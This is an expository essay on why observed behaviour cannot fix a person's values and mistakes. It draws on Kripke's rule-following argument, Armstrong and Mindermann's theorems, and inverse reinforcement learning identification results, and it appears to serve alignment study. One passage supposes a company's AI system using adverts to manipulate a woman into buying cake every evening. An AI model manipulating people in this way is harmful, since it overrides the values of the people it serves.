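Here r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and the sum runs over every other outcome x that it might affect. In the simplest case, the impact on each one is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where P is the probability according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is then −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is 6. It would be 0 if she believed she was already immune.

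The same calculation can limit how we interpret the woman's cake purchases. Suppose we know that she gives serious illness a value of −1,000 compared with staying well, and believes that each piece of cake raises her risk by 0.3 percentage points. The added risk from one piece then has a value of −3 to her. If nothing else is at stake, she wants the cake overall only if she values eating it at more than 3 for its own sake. Someone who says that her purchases show what she wants must accept that she values it this much, which other evidence might make implausible. If eating the cake is worth only 2 to her, its total value is −1, and buying it is a mistake by her own standards.

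This can expose a conflict that isn't visible from her purchases alone, but only if the analyst already knows several of her values. The analyst would have to infer these from her other choices or from what she says, which may also contain mistakes. The method also assumes that values fit together as the formula describes, and the analyst still has to decide whether a craving for cake belongs in r(o) or in the planner.

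de Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a value depends on a false belief. A person may want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. An AI system could help them get what they want now, or what they would want if they knew the risks. The formula gives an answer for either set of beliefs, but it doesn't say which set to use.

The structure also does not solve the problem of reversed values that Shah and colleagues faced. The formula still holds if every value changes sign, so Miriam could want the flu, value vaccination at −6 and always choose the worse option.

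## Two arguments that behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes

It is hard to say what rules out the idea that Miriam wants the flu and always picks the worse option, though most people would dismiss it. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar difficulty in simple arithmetic, and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a version of it for preferences.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out an argument that he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, without quite endorsing it. Imagine that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic then tells him that he should have said 5, because by "plus" he has always meant a different function, called quus:

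x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic's suggestion is absurd, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The sceptic allows him a perfect memory and complete knowledge of his own mind, so he can't have forgotten what he meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the fact must both pick out plus rather than quus and show why 125 is the answer he ought to give.

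Jones could appeal to a more basic rule. To add 68 and 57, he counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" he may have meant "quount", which gives the usual answer unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. Any rule Jones offers to explain "count" will need explaining in turn.

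### Dispositions and mistakes

A more promising answer appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way if something happens. A glass is disposed to break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. On this proposal, Jones meant plus because he would have said 125 if asked. His dispositions together are close to a policy, so Kripke was in effect considering whether a complete policy would settle which rule a person follows.

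Kripke thought it would not, partly because Jones's dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are too long for Jones to take in during his lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Kripke pointed out that nobody knows what Jones would do with a brain big enough to take them in, so we can't assume he would still give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) adds that some of these sums might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain Jones would also beat the world's best chess player, but that doesn't mean he has the potential to do so now.

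Kripke's point about mistakes matters more for inferring values. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries when adding. Asked for 19 + 19, she works out that 9 + 9 is 18, writes down the 8, forgets to carry the 1 and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means plus and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and her answer is right.

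We cannot fix this by counting only what Smith would say in ideal conditions, with nothing interfering, because we would need to know which rule she is following to decide what counts as interference. If she forgets to carry even when she is rested and sober, the ideal conditions have to exclude the forgetting itself. But we regard forgetting as interference only because we already take her to mean plus. If she meant the other function, an impulse to carry would count as interference instead.

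The same thing happens in the bakery example if an analyst excludes the evenings after the woman's bad days, because doing so assumes that a bad day distorts her choices rather than giving her a reason to want cake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way around this problem that Jared Warren proposed in 2020. Someone means plus if they nearly always give the sum under normal conditions, when drink, drugs, exhaustion and the like are not affecting their thinking, and if the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as they answer more questions. This definition doesn't refer to what the person means. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clear-headed person could still mean some other function and keep making mistakes in computing it. This will not worry many people in Jones's case, but Smith's is harder, because if she forgets to carry even when her head is clear,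 she does not mean plus under this simple version of Warren's proposal.

Kripke's most basic complaint was that dispositions describe what someone will do, not what they should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he said at a seminar in 2021 that he meant only a conditional "should". If Jones wants to keep to what he meant by "plus", he should say 125. A mistake in this sense is a failure by the person's own standards, which is also what most researchers mean by a mistaken choice.

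Another answer is that plus is simpler than quus. The philosopher David Lewis defended a version of this answer, arguing that quus is "worse by a disjunction" and so a less natural thing to mean. Kripke objected that Jones doesn't work out what he means by looking for the simplest explanation of his past sums. This objection is weaker for an outside observer, who has to look for explanations. However, appealing to simplicity works much better for Jones than for Smith. Adding each column and ignoring the carry is simpler than real addition, and much simpler than real addition plus a persistent lapse, so the simplest account of Smith's answers is that she follows this procedure and never makes a mistake.

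### Replies to Kripke

Kripke's own solution was to look beyond the individual. We can say Jones means plus if his answers agree with ours often enough and he accepts correction when they don't. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), which uses Kripke's argument to test whether AI models follow rules, notes that this works less well for a model, because a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments, whereas other people go on correcting a speaker. Correction by other people would settle Smith's case, since everyone who can add agrees about carrying. It helps less in the bakery case, because the woman's friends disapproving of cake would not make it true that she wants to stop.

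Kripke suggested in a footnote that linguists would have to reconsider the notion of competence, which attributes rules to speakers. Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that people can follow rules their neighbours don't share. Visitors who say "I want for to do it myself" are following the rules of their own dialect, and a person who grew up alone on an island could follow rules too. Chomsky took a person's rules to be a state of part of their mind. Linguists can support a theory about that state with evidence, as other scientists do with their theories, but they can't prove it.

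This is a good answer to anyone who merely complains that linguists can't be certain. Chomsky's theory at the time also gave linguists a reason to ignore quus-like grammars. In that theory, children choose among a small number of settings, such as whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. No setting puts verbs before their objects until 2050 and after them from then on.

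The reply is weaker on mistakes, because a speaker's mental state causes their slips as well as their correct sentences. Kripke had made a similar point about machines. A calculator with a worn gear does what its parts make it do, and its answers are wrong only relative to what its designer intended. People have no designer to consult, so some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, use biological function as the standard instead (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*). For preferences, this risks treating evolution's results as the person's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann deny that the two are roughly the same.

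In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Jerry Fodor argued that physicists can use the ideal gas laws without knowing what would happen if a real gas met all the laws' conditions. By the same reasoning, we don't need to know what a giant brain would do to Jones to say that he would give the sum if memory were no obstacle. This largely answers the worry about very long numbers, but it doesn't help with Smith. Physicists can say what they are leaving out, such as the size of the molecules, without assuming the law they want to establish, but nobody has said why we should leave out Smith's failure to carry without first assuming that she means plus.

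Fodor also had a theory of error that doesn't rely on ideal conditions. On this theory, the mistaken use of a word depends on its correct use, but not the other way round. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may call it a "horse", but only because they use that word for horses. If they stopped using it for horses, they would stop making the mistake. But if they learned to recognise cows in the dark, they would still call horses "horses".

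Fodor's test can identify some mistakes. Suppose the woman buys a carob cake believing that it is chocolate. She buys it only because she likes chocolate, and she would still buy chocolate cake if she learned to tell the two apart, so the carob cake was the mistake. But in the case of temptation, her buying cake on some evenings doesn't depend on her going without it on others, or the other way round, so the test can't show which evenings are the lapses.

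In 2024, philosophers applied Wittgenstein's remarks to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In one of their examples, a machine told to store as many oranges as possible crushes them to make room. A programmer can forbid crushing, but no list of exceptions will cover every case. People understand such instructions because they share habits, training and a culture, so the philosophers suggest training AI systems on how varied groups of people carry out instructions in practice. They set aside cases in which a machine reproduces someone's bias as that person intended. A system trained this way might learn exactly what the woman means by "bring me a cake" without learning whether asking for it was a mistake.

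### Any values fit any behaviour

Like Christiano in his "easy" problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. In their model, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, written p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. They prove it by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

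Suppose the woman in the cake example buys cake after every bad day at work and walks past the bakery after every good one. The table gives three artificial decompositions of this behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and one that people might find reasonable.

| Decomposition | Rewards after a bad day | Rewards after a good day | Planner | What would serve these values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
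| She values doing whatever she does | Buying 1, walking past 0 | Buying 0, walking past 1 | Picks the highest reward | Leaving everything as it is |
| The same with both parts reversed | Buying −1, walking past 0 | Buying 0, walking past −1 | Picks the lowest reward | Making her do the opposite every evening |
| She values nothing and has a fixed habit | 0 for both | 0 for both | Buys after bad days, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |
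| She wants to stop, but bad days weaken her resolve | Buying −1, walking past 0 | Buying −1, walking past 0 | Picks the highest reward after good days and the lowest after bad ones | Help after bad days |

All four readings predict the same purchases. On the first she never makes a mistake, on the second she makes one every evening, and on the third there is nothing for her to be mistaken about. On the fourth she chooses correctly on some evenings and makes a mistake on others.

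Watching her in another town would tell the observer more about π, but it would not help, because the same constructions work for the longer description. This problem is worse than the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, because an observer can remove some of that ambiguity by studying a person in enough different environments.

Probabilities don't get round the theorem either. To judge how strongly her behaviour supports a reward function R, an analyst needs

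P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over every possible planner. The last term is how probable each planner was before the analyst saw any behaviour, and it has to come from somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### How badly an AI system could do

An AI system that doesn't know which reward function is right might try to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. Let V(σ, R) be the total reward that a system following policy σ can expect if R is the true reward function. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

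Reg(σ, R) = max V(σ′, R) − V(σ, R),

where the maximum is over all policies σ′. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The half comes from a short argument. The largest possible regret, M, arises under some reward function R when the system follows a bad policy instead of the best one, so the two policies differ in value by M under R. If R is true, any policy σ falls short of the best policy by V(best, R) − V(σ, R). If −R is true, the bad policy becomes a good one, and σ falls short of it by V(σ, R) − V(bad, R). These two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

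Suppose the system must decide whether to order the woman a cake for one evening, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Ordering it when cake is worth −1 and going without is worth 1 gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the system tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

The theorem covers the worst case without showing how likely it is. If the system had good reason to be 99% sure that the woman wanted cake, and the rewards were −1 and 1, ordering one would give an expected regret of only 0.02. The bound is therefore serious only if the system has no good reason to think some reward functions more likely than others. One reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this theorem added little to Everitt's and advised them to emphasise their results about simplicity more.

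### Why simplicity does not single out the right values

Similar theorems exist for prediction. They show that no method of learning from data beats the others if every logically possible pattern is equally likely. Scientists usually escape them with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it in its most general form, in which the complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then prove that the degenerate decompositions are close to the simplest available. For the woman with the fixed habit, the proof goes like this:

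1. Take the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces her policy.
3. Add an instruction to turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and set every reward to 0.

The added instructions are short, so the new decomposition is at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The other two degenerate decompositions need only a few more short instructions, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.

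Reversing a decomposition is just as easy. If −p is the planner that flips the sign of every reward before handing them to p, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed version of any decomposition is therefore about as short as the original, including the reversed version of the right one.

Both proofs assume a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the woman's true values and planner, and that decomposition would then be the simplest. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule this one out, but it would have the answer built in.

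Two decompositions that are "about as short" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. The usual way of turning length into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so a decomposition 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. If the right decomposition were the shortest, a small difference in length could be enough to distinguish it from the degenerate ones. The reversed decomposition is harder to exclude this way, because it need not be longer than the right one. Engineers write programs that maximise rewards and programs that minimise costs, and neither kind needs to be longer. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour calculated costs and chose the lowest, an AI system that treated those costs as rewards would pursue whatever she most wanted to avoid.

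A reversed reading can even be fairly natural. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. The odds are against it, but he is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and, relying on the odds, expect to win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and, relying on his confidence, expect to lose. These values are exact opposites, but she acts sensibly on her beliefs either way. We would normally find out which reading is right by seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already assume a great deal about how people think when we interpret them this way.

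Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Some count a program's running time as well as its length, but the fixed habit takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each degenerate decomposition makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but not a mixture in which the woman acts from habit on weekdays and, at weekends, values doing whatever she does.

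### The step without a proof

These theorems show that the degenerate decompositions are close to the shortest possible, but not how long the reasonable one is. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor fails also requires the reasonable decomposition to be clearly longer than the shortest. They call this a conjecture and support it with three arguments.

One argument is that a reasonable decomposition of behaviour into values and mistakes contains an enormous amount of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the strength of each such effect for that person in every situation.

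A second argument is that people's judgments about rationality vary even when the behaviour is the same. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers with the same complete record of a person's behaviour would disagree about whether a choice was a mistake, their judgments must depend partly on the observers themselves.

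Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, and none has succeeded. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as evidence rather than proof. A theorem in an earlier draft of their paper assumed that people's biases are complex. The reviewer who preferred the results on simplicity called that assumption strong and asked for more support, but found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

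### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepts the theorems but thinks the argument as a whole proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, such as where the planets started. They could instead say that there were no initial conditions and that the law is "these events happen", followed by a complete list. Or they could put the complete list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. By the same steps, both of these theories are nearly as short as the shortest theory. If this reasoning shows that Occam's razor can't find people's values, it also seems to show that it can't find the laws of physics.

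He also thinks that the three supporting arguments fail, because the reasonable decomposition could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If the woman's brain does contain a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might run that planner on that reward function. Every degenerate decomposition would then have to include this program and add something to it, so the reasonable decomposition would be the simplest.

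A program that contains more information doesn't have to be longer. For example, a very short program can print a million 9s, and it also contains the fact that they are all the same. The long search by philosophers and economists doesn't prove that the answer is complex, since physicists haven't finished their search either.

Armstrong's best reply is that we want a theory of someone's values so that we can act on it, and two theories that predict the same behaviour can call for different actions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but this hardly matters because engineers could use either. Two accounts of the woman's values can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI system trying to satisfy those values would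 fill her kitchen with cake under one account and remove the cake under the other.

Kokotajlo answers that physicists want more than predictions. They also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, for instance if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. The theory whose only law is a list of actual events implies that nothing would have changed. This is a fair point, but it also suggests why physics is easier. Physicists can throw a ball at many speeds and watch the same law apply each time, whereas nobody can keep a person's planner fixed and give them different values to see what they would do. Paying people in lottery tickets, as Filan suggested, comes close, but only if we assume they want to win.

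Armstrong also argues that the right decomposition must produce both the woman's behaviour and a record of which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. A program that produces both should be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo replies that this assumes what Armstrong needs to show. If the woman's brain works by running a planner on a reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour already contains the planner and the reward function.

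Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning planners from data, sides mostly with Armstrong. He expects a huge number of decompositions to be about as simple as the right one, so it would take great luck for the right one to be the simplest. Kokotajlo objects that luck isn't needed, because adding a twist to a theory makes it longer. His objection holds if the other decompositions are modified versions of the right one, as they would be if the brain worked the way Kokotajlo describes. Shah doubts it does. He thinks physics probably runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting point, but he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did.

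Kokotajlo has shown that one step of the argument lacks a proof, and that whether it is true depends partly on how brains work. But a problem remains even in his most favourable case. Suppose we had the shortest program for the woman's behaviour, and one part of it made cake more attractive after a bad day. We could count that part as one of her values or as a flaw in her planner, and the program would be about the same length either way. Kokotajlo accepts something close to this. He suspects that a good theory of the brain will have many components, and that people will have to argue about which ones an AI system should respect and which it should improve on.

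Simplicity can still help in ordinary cases. Kokotajlo imagines someone who gives little to charity, gives publicly and chooses ineffective causes. This person might care about the poor but be stingy, vain and badly informed, or they might want other people to think they care. The second explanation is simpler, and many of us would believe it for that reason. However, both explanations depend on the assumption that people usually do things that get them what they want.

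### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of idea a normative assumption. It can be about which values are likely or about what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Their theorems apply to human observers too, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

All the methods described so far for inferring preferences rely on at least one assumption about the planner or the rewards that does not come from observed behaviour. The Boltzmann model assumes that the rationality parameter β is not negative. Evans and colleagues modelled giving in to temptation as part of the planner. Shah and colleagues either supplied some of the rewards or started from a nearly rational planner.

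The three degenerate decompositions are easy to exclude. An analyst can rule out the reversed one by assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want, the fixed habit by assuming that they want something, and the fully rational one by assuming that they sometimes make mistakes. But Armstrong notes that slightly altered versions will take their place, such as one in which a person acts from habit only on weekdays. An analyst who keeps adding assumptions until only the right decomposition is left will more or less have specified it by hand.

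Manipulation shows why the choice of assumptions matters. Suppose a company's AI system finds adverts that make the woman buy cake every evening. She may value cake whenever she has seen an advert, in which case the system has helped her. Or her values may be unchanged, and the adverts have overridden them. Both explanations fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides someone's values when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly.

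This definition already requires an account of her values. It also has an awkward consequence if the woman chooses badly by her own standards. A system that took over her choices could then serve her values better than one that left her alone, and leaving her alone would count as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include a notion of self-determination, so someone who thinks it matters that she makes her own choices would have to add that as an assumption.

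### What linguists gain by limiting the possible grammars

More behaviour could separate plus from quus, but not the degenerate decompositions. Plus and quus give the same answers to the sums Jones has done but different answers to 68 + 57, so we can separate them by asking him. The four readings of the woman's evenings predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life. Smith is a closer match to her case, because he may mean plus and forget to carry, or mean something else and make no mistakes. In both cases, the simpler reading tends to be the one without mistakes. Kripke's sceptic also goes further, concluding that there is no fact about what Jones means. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show only that the woman's behaviour doesn't reveal what she values, and leave open whether there is a fact about it.

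Both arguments depend on allowing any function, however strange, as a candidate. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) shows how limiting the candidates can rule out the strange ones. It considers functions on lists for which removing an item before applying the function has the same effect as removing it afterwards. Suppose such a function reverses every list of two items and we apply it to [2, 4, 3]. Removing the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the answer. Removing the 2 shows that 3 comes before 4, and removing the 3 shows that 4 comes before 2. The answer must therefore be [3, 4, 2], which rules out any quus-like alternative.

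Linguists gain something similar by considering only grammars that a child could learn. The program that learned verbs could likewise estimate its own error rate because it allowed only three types of verb. These limits are theories that evidence can count against. If linguists found a community whose verbs changed position on a fixed date, they would have to widen the set of grammars they consider. They can also test proposed limits on memory in experiments unrelated to grammar.

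Linguists also need assumptions. They assume that speakers' considered judgments about clear cases mostly reflect the grammar, and judging a sentence is behaviour too. But few people dispute that assumption, and the limit on possible grammars rules out the reversed reading that causes so much trouble for preferences. In principle, a speaker could have a grammar that generates exactly the strings of words that English forbids, and could always say what that grammar rules out. No human language has such a grammar, so linguists can ignore the possibility. An analyst who considered only the values that people actually have still could not rule out either wanting cake or wanting to give it up.

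## What can be inferred once a theory of mistakes is assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to an observer who knows neither the planner nor the reward function. Most researchers avoid that situation by assuming a planner, which amounts to adopting a theory of mistakes. But even with the right planner and unlimited data, a person's choices do not determine every reward.

Someone who faces 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each has 30 rewards, one for each action in each situation. An observer can learn how often the person takes each action, but the 3 probabilities in a situation must add up to 1, so any 2 determine the third. The observer therefore has only 20 independent numbers from which to work out 30 rewards. To get a single answer, they must fix 10 rewards by assumption, one in each situation.

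### Fixing one reward in each situation

Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly from a few options when each choice affects what they face later. John Rust's best-known example, from 1987, was a bus company manager deciding when to replace engines. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backwards from such choices to the rewards. With a rationality parameter β of 1, the starting point is

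ln(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is that action's reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Observed choices supply the left side, but they give only differences between actions. As Rawat and Rust explain, an analyst who knows how the person discounts the future and what each action leads to still needs to know the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. The rest then follow.

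Suppose the woman in the cake example can go straight home from work or take a road that leads to the bakery. She takes the bakery road on 60% of evenings, and buys cake on 70% of her visits. Each step into the future counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An analyst who assumes that going straight home and leaving the bakery without cake are both worth 0 can reason as follows:

1. In the bakery, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so buying cake has a reward of 0.85.
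2. Being in the bakery, with that choice still to make, is worth ln(exp(0.85) + exp(0)) ≈ 1.204.
3. At work, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so taking the bakery road is worth 0.405 in total. The prospect of the bakery accounts for 0.9 × 1.204 ≈ 1.084 of this, so the walk itself has a reward of 0.405 − 1.084 ≈ −0.68.

On this account, she enjoys cake and dislikes the walk. Another analyst might assume that buying cake is worth 0 to her. The same steps would then lead to the conclusion that she gets nothing from cake but hates leaving without it.

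| Action | Rewards if she enjoys cake | Rewards if she hates leaving without it |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight home | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the bakery road | −0.68 | 0.08 |
| Buying cake | 0.85 | 0 |
| Leaving without cake | 0 | −0.85 |

Both sets of rewards reproduce her choices exactly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes another convention, in which the rewards in each situation add up to zero. In the bakery, the rewards would then be 0.42 for buying cake and −0.42 for leaving without it. Each convention selects one set of rewards, but her choices provide no evidence for that set over the others.

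Sometimes there is a plausible anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction online, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story was worth 0 from then on. That seems reasonable for most readers, but a value of 0 would be harder to defend for the woman leaving the bakery without cake, because she might feel proud or deprived.

An analyst can also fit any behaviour perfectly by setting each reward to the logarithm of the action's probability. In the bakery, exp(ln 0.7) + exp(ln 0.3) = 1, and ln 1 = 0, so the value of being there is zero. Every other situation also has a value of zero, so the future never affects her choices. Under this method, someone who saves for years to buy a house would appear to enjoy making the deposits themselves.

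### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general way to change rewards without changing the best behaviour, called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, known as its potential, and let

R′ = R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation),

where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. To get from the woman who enjoys cake to the one who hates leaving without it, give the bakery a potential of 0.85, and work and home a potential of 0. The bakery road then gains 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.76, and both actions in the bakery lose 0.85.

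The changes cancel over a whole evening. If she enjoys cake, a trip on which she buys some is worth −0.68 + 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.08. If she hates leaving without it, the trip is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08. On longer journeys, each step subtracts what the previous one added for reaching the current situation. That leaves only the potential of the starting point, which lowers the value of every plan from there by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Noisy choices don't change either, because they depend only on differences between actions in the same situation.

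For a person who chooses noisily, no other ambiguity remains if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and the analyst knows the planner, the discount factor and the consequences of each action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to situations and actions that vary continuously, such as a car's position and steering angle.

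Adding the same constant to every reward looks like a simpler change, but it is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out. An extra 1 for every step would make the bakery road more attractive, because getting home that way takes two steps instead of one.

### When the ambiguity matters

The two accounts of the woman make the same predictions for some changes to her evenings and different predictions for others. If the price of cake rises by an amount worth 0.5 to her, both predict that she will take the bakery road on 53% of evenings and buy cake on 59% of her visits. The price rise lowers the reward for buying by 0.5 in both accounts, so they still differ only by potential shaping.

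Now suppose roadworks divert the bakery road, so that it still leads home but no longer passes the bakery. If she enjoys cake, only the unpleasant walk now affects her choice, and the model predicts she will take that road on 34% of evenings. If she hates leaving without cake, the model predicts 52%, because the 0.08 for taking the road still includes the appeal of a bakery she no longer reaches. No record of her evenings before the roadworks could show which prediction was right.

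The ambiguity is greater if a reward can also depend on an action's chance outcome. Suppose the bakery sells a surprise bag, which contains cake half the time and a roll half the time, and a bag is worth 5 to her. Cake and a roll might be worth 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If the bakery starts putting cake in nine bags out of ten, a bag will be worth 9, 5 or 1, respectively.

Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the consequences of actions, however small, can have this effect. Whatever the person's behaviour, some of the reward functions that fit it will produce rankings of policies in the new environment that differ about as much as possible. Extreme values show how a small change can matter so much. Cake at 1,000 and a roll at −990 also average 5, but raising the chance of cake from 50% to 51% would make a bag worth about 25, and lowering it to 49% would make it worth about −15.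 Few people have such extreme values, but the theorem allows every possible reward function, so an analyst who can rule them out will face less ambiguity than it suggests.

Observing people in more than one environment also helps. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ sufficiently between them. The roadworks would provide a second environment for the woman. If she then took the diverted road on 34% of evenings, the analyst could reject the account in which she hates leaving without cake, though this would still rely on the assumed planner.

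A program can also try to learn the potential separately from the reward. Justin Fu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, the robot learned to crawl when trained on the separated reward, but failed completely when trained by an earlier imitation method. Their proof that the method finds the right reward covers only worlds where actions have predictable results and rewards depend on the situation alone.

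### Why beliefs and preferences cannot both be left open

So far, the analyst has known what people expect their actions to lead to. If the analyst doesn't know those beliefs either, there are 270 more unknowns to infer from the same 20 numbers. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a person has 30 sets of beliefs about which situation will come next. Each set has 10 probabilities that add up to 1, so 9 of them are free.

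If the chance of getting cake at the bakery is worth 5 to the woman, she may value cake at 5 and feel sure that there will be some, or she may value it at 10 and expect it to be sold out half the time. Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match how often things really happen. They can then estimate the beliefs from observed frequencies. The assumption fails for anyone who is misinformed, and their false beliefs then distort the inferred rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives a similar warning about anything else the model leaves out. For example, if the model omits bridge heights, a lorry driver who avoids a low bridge may appear to dislike the road under it.

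The alternative is to assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players, in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, a clearer goal than most activities have. They also placed some restrictions on what the players could believe, then inferred how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

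Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who don't know what their options are worth and must spend effort to find out. Someone who balances this effort against its benefits chooses option a with probability

P(a) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ),

where v(a) is what the option is really worth on that occasion, λ is the cost of information, and P₀(a) is how often the person would choose a on average, over all the circumstances they think possible. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ and an extra weight for each option. The weight can mislead an analyst who leaves it out. Suppose that cake is usually the better choice, so the woman's weights are 70% for cake and 30% for abstaining. On an evening when the two are equally good, she will still buy cake with a probability of 70%, and the ordinary Boltzmann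 model will imply that she prefers it that evening.

Kristensen and Zhu show that, given enough variation in the data, analysts can recover important parts of the payoffs and the cost of information without knowing what people believed beforehand. They can also recover those beliefs if people don't differ in ways missing from the data. If people do, the analysts must also assume that the beliefs are not too far from the truth.

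### Which errors in the assumed planner are tolerable

Skalse and Abate also consider what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong planner. They compare three common assumptions: that people always choose the best action, that they follow the Boltzmann model, or that they follow the version used in maximum-entropy IRL, where people allow for the randomness of their own later choices.

Perfect choices can be less informative than noisy ones. Suppose a person can buy cake, a roll or nothing. If they always buy cake, an analyst who assumes perfect choice learns that they like cake best, but not whether they prefer a roll to nothing. If they instead buy cake 70% of the time, a roll 20% and nothing 10%, the analyst can infer the whole order, provided the Boltzmann model is right. The whole order matters when a system trying to help can't provide the best option, for instance because the cake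 has sold out.

The table shows what Skalse and Abate prove for an analyst who uses the inferred rewards in the same environment, leaving aside some trivially small problems.

| Assumed planner | What behaviour reveals if the assumption is right | Errors that leave the full ranking of policies correct | Errors that leave the best policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | Which policies are best | None | None |
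| Boltzmann | The full ranking of policies | A wrong value of β | Any noise that leaves the best action the most likely one in every situation |
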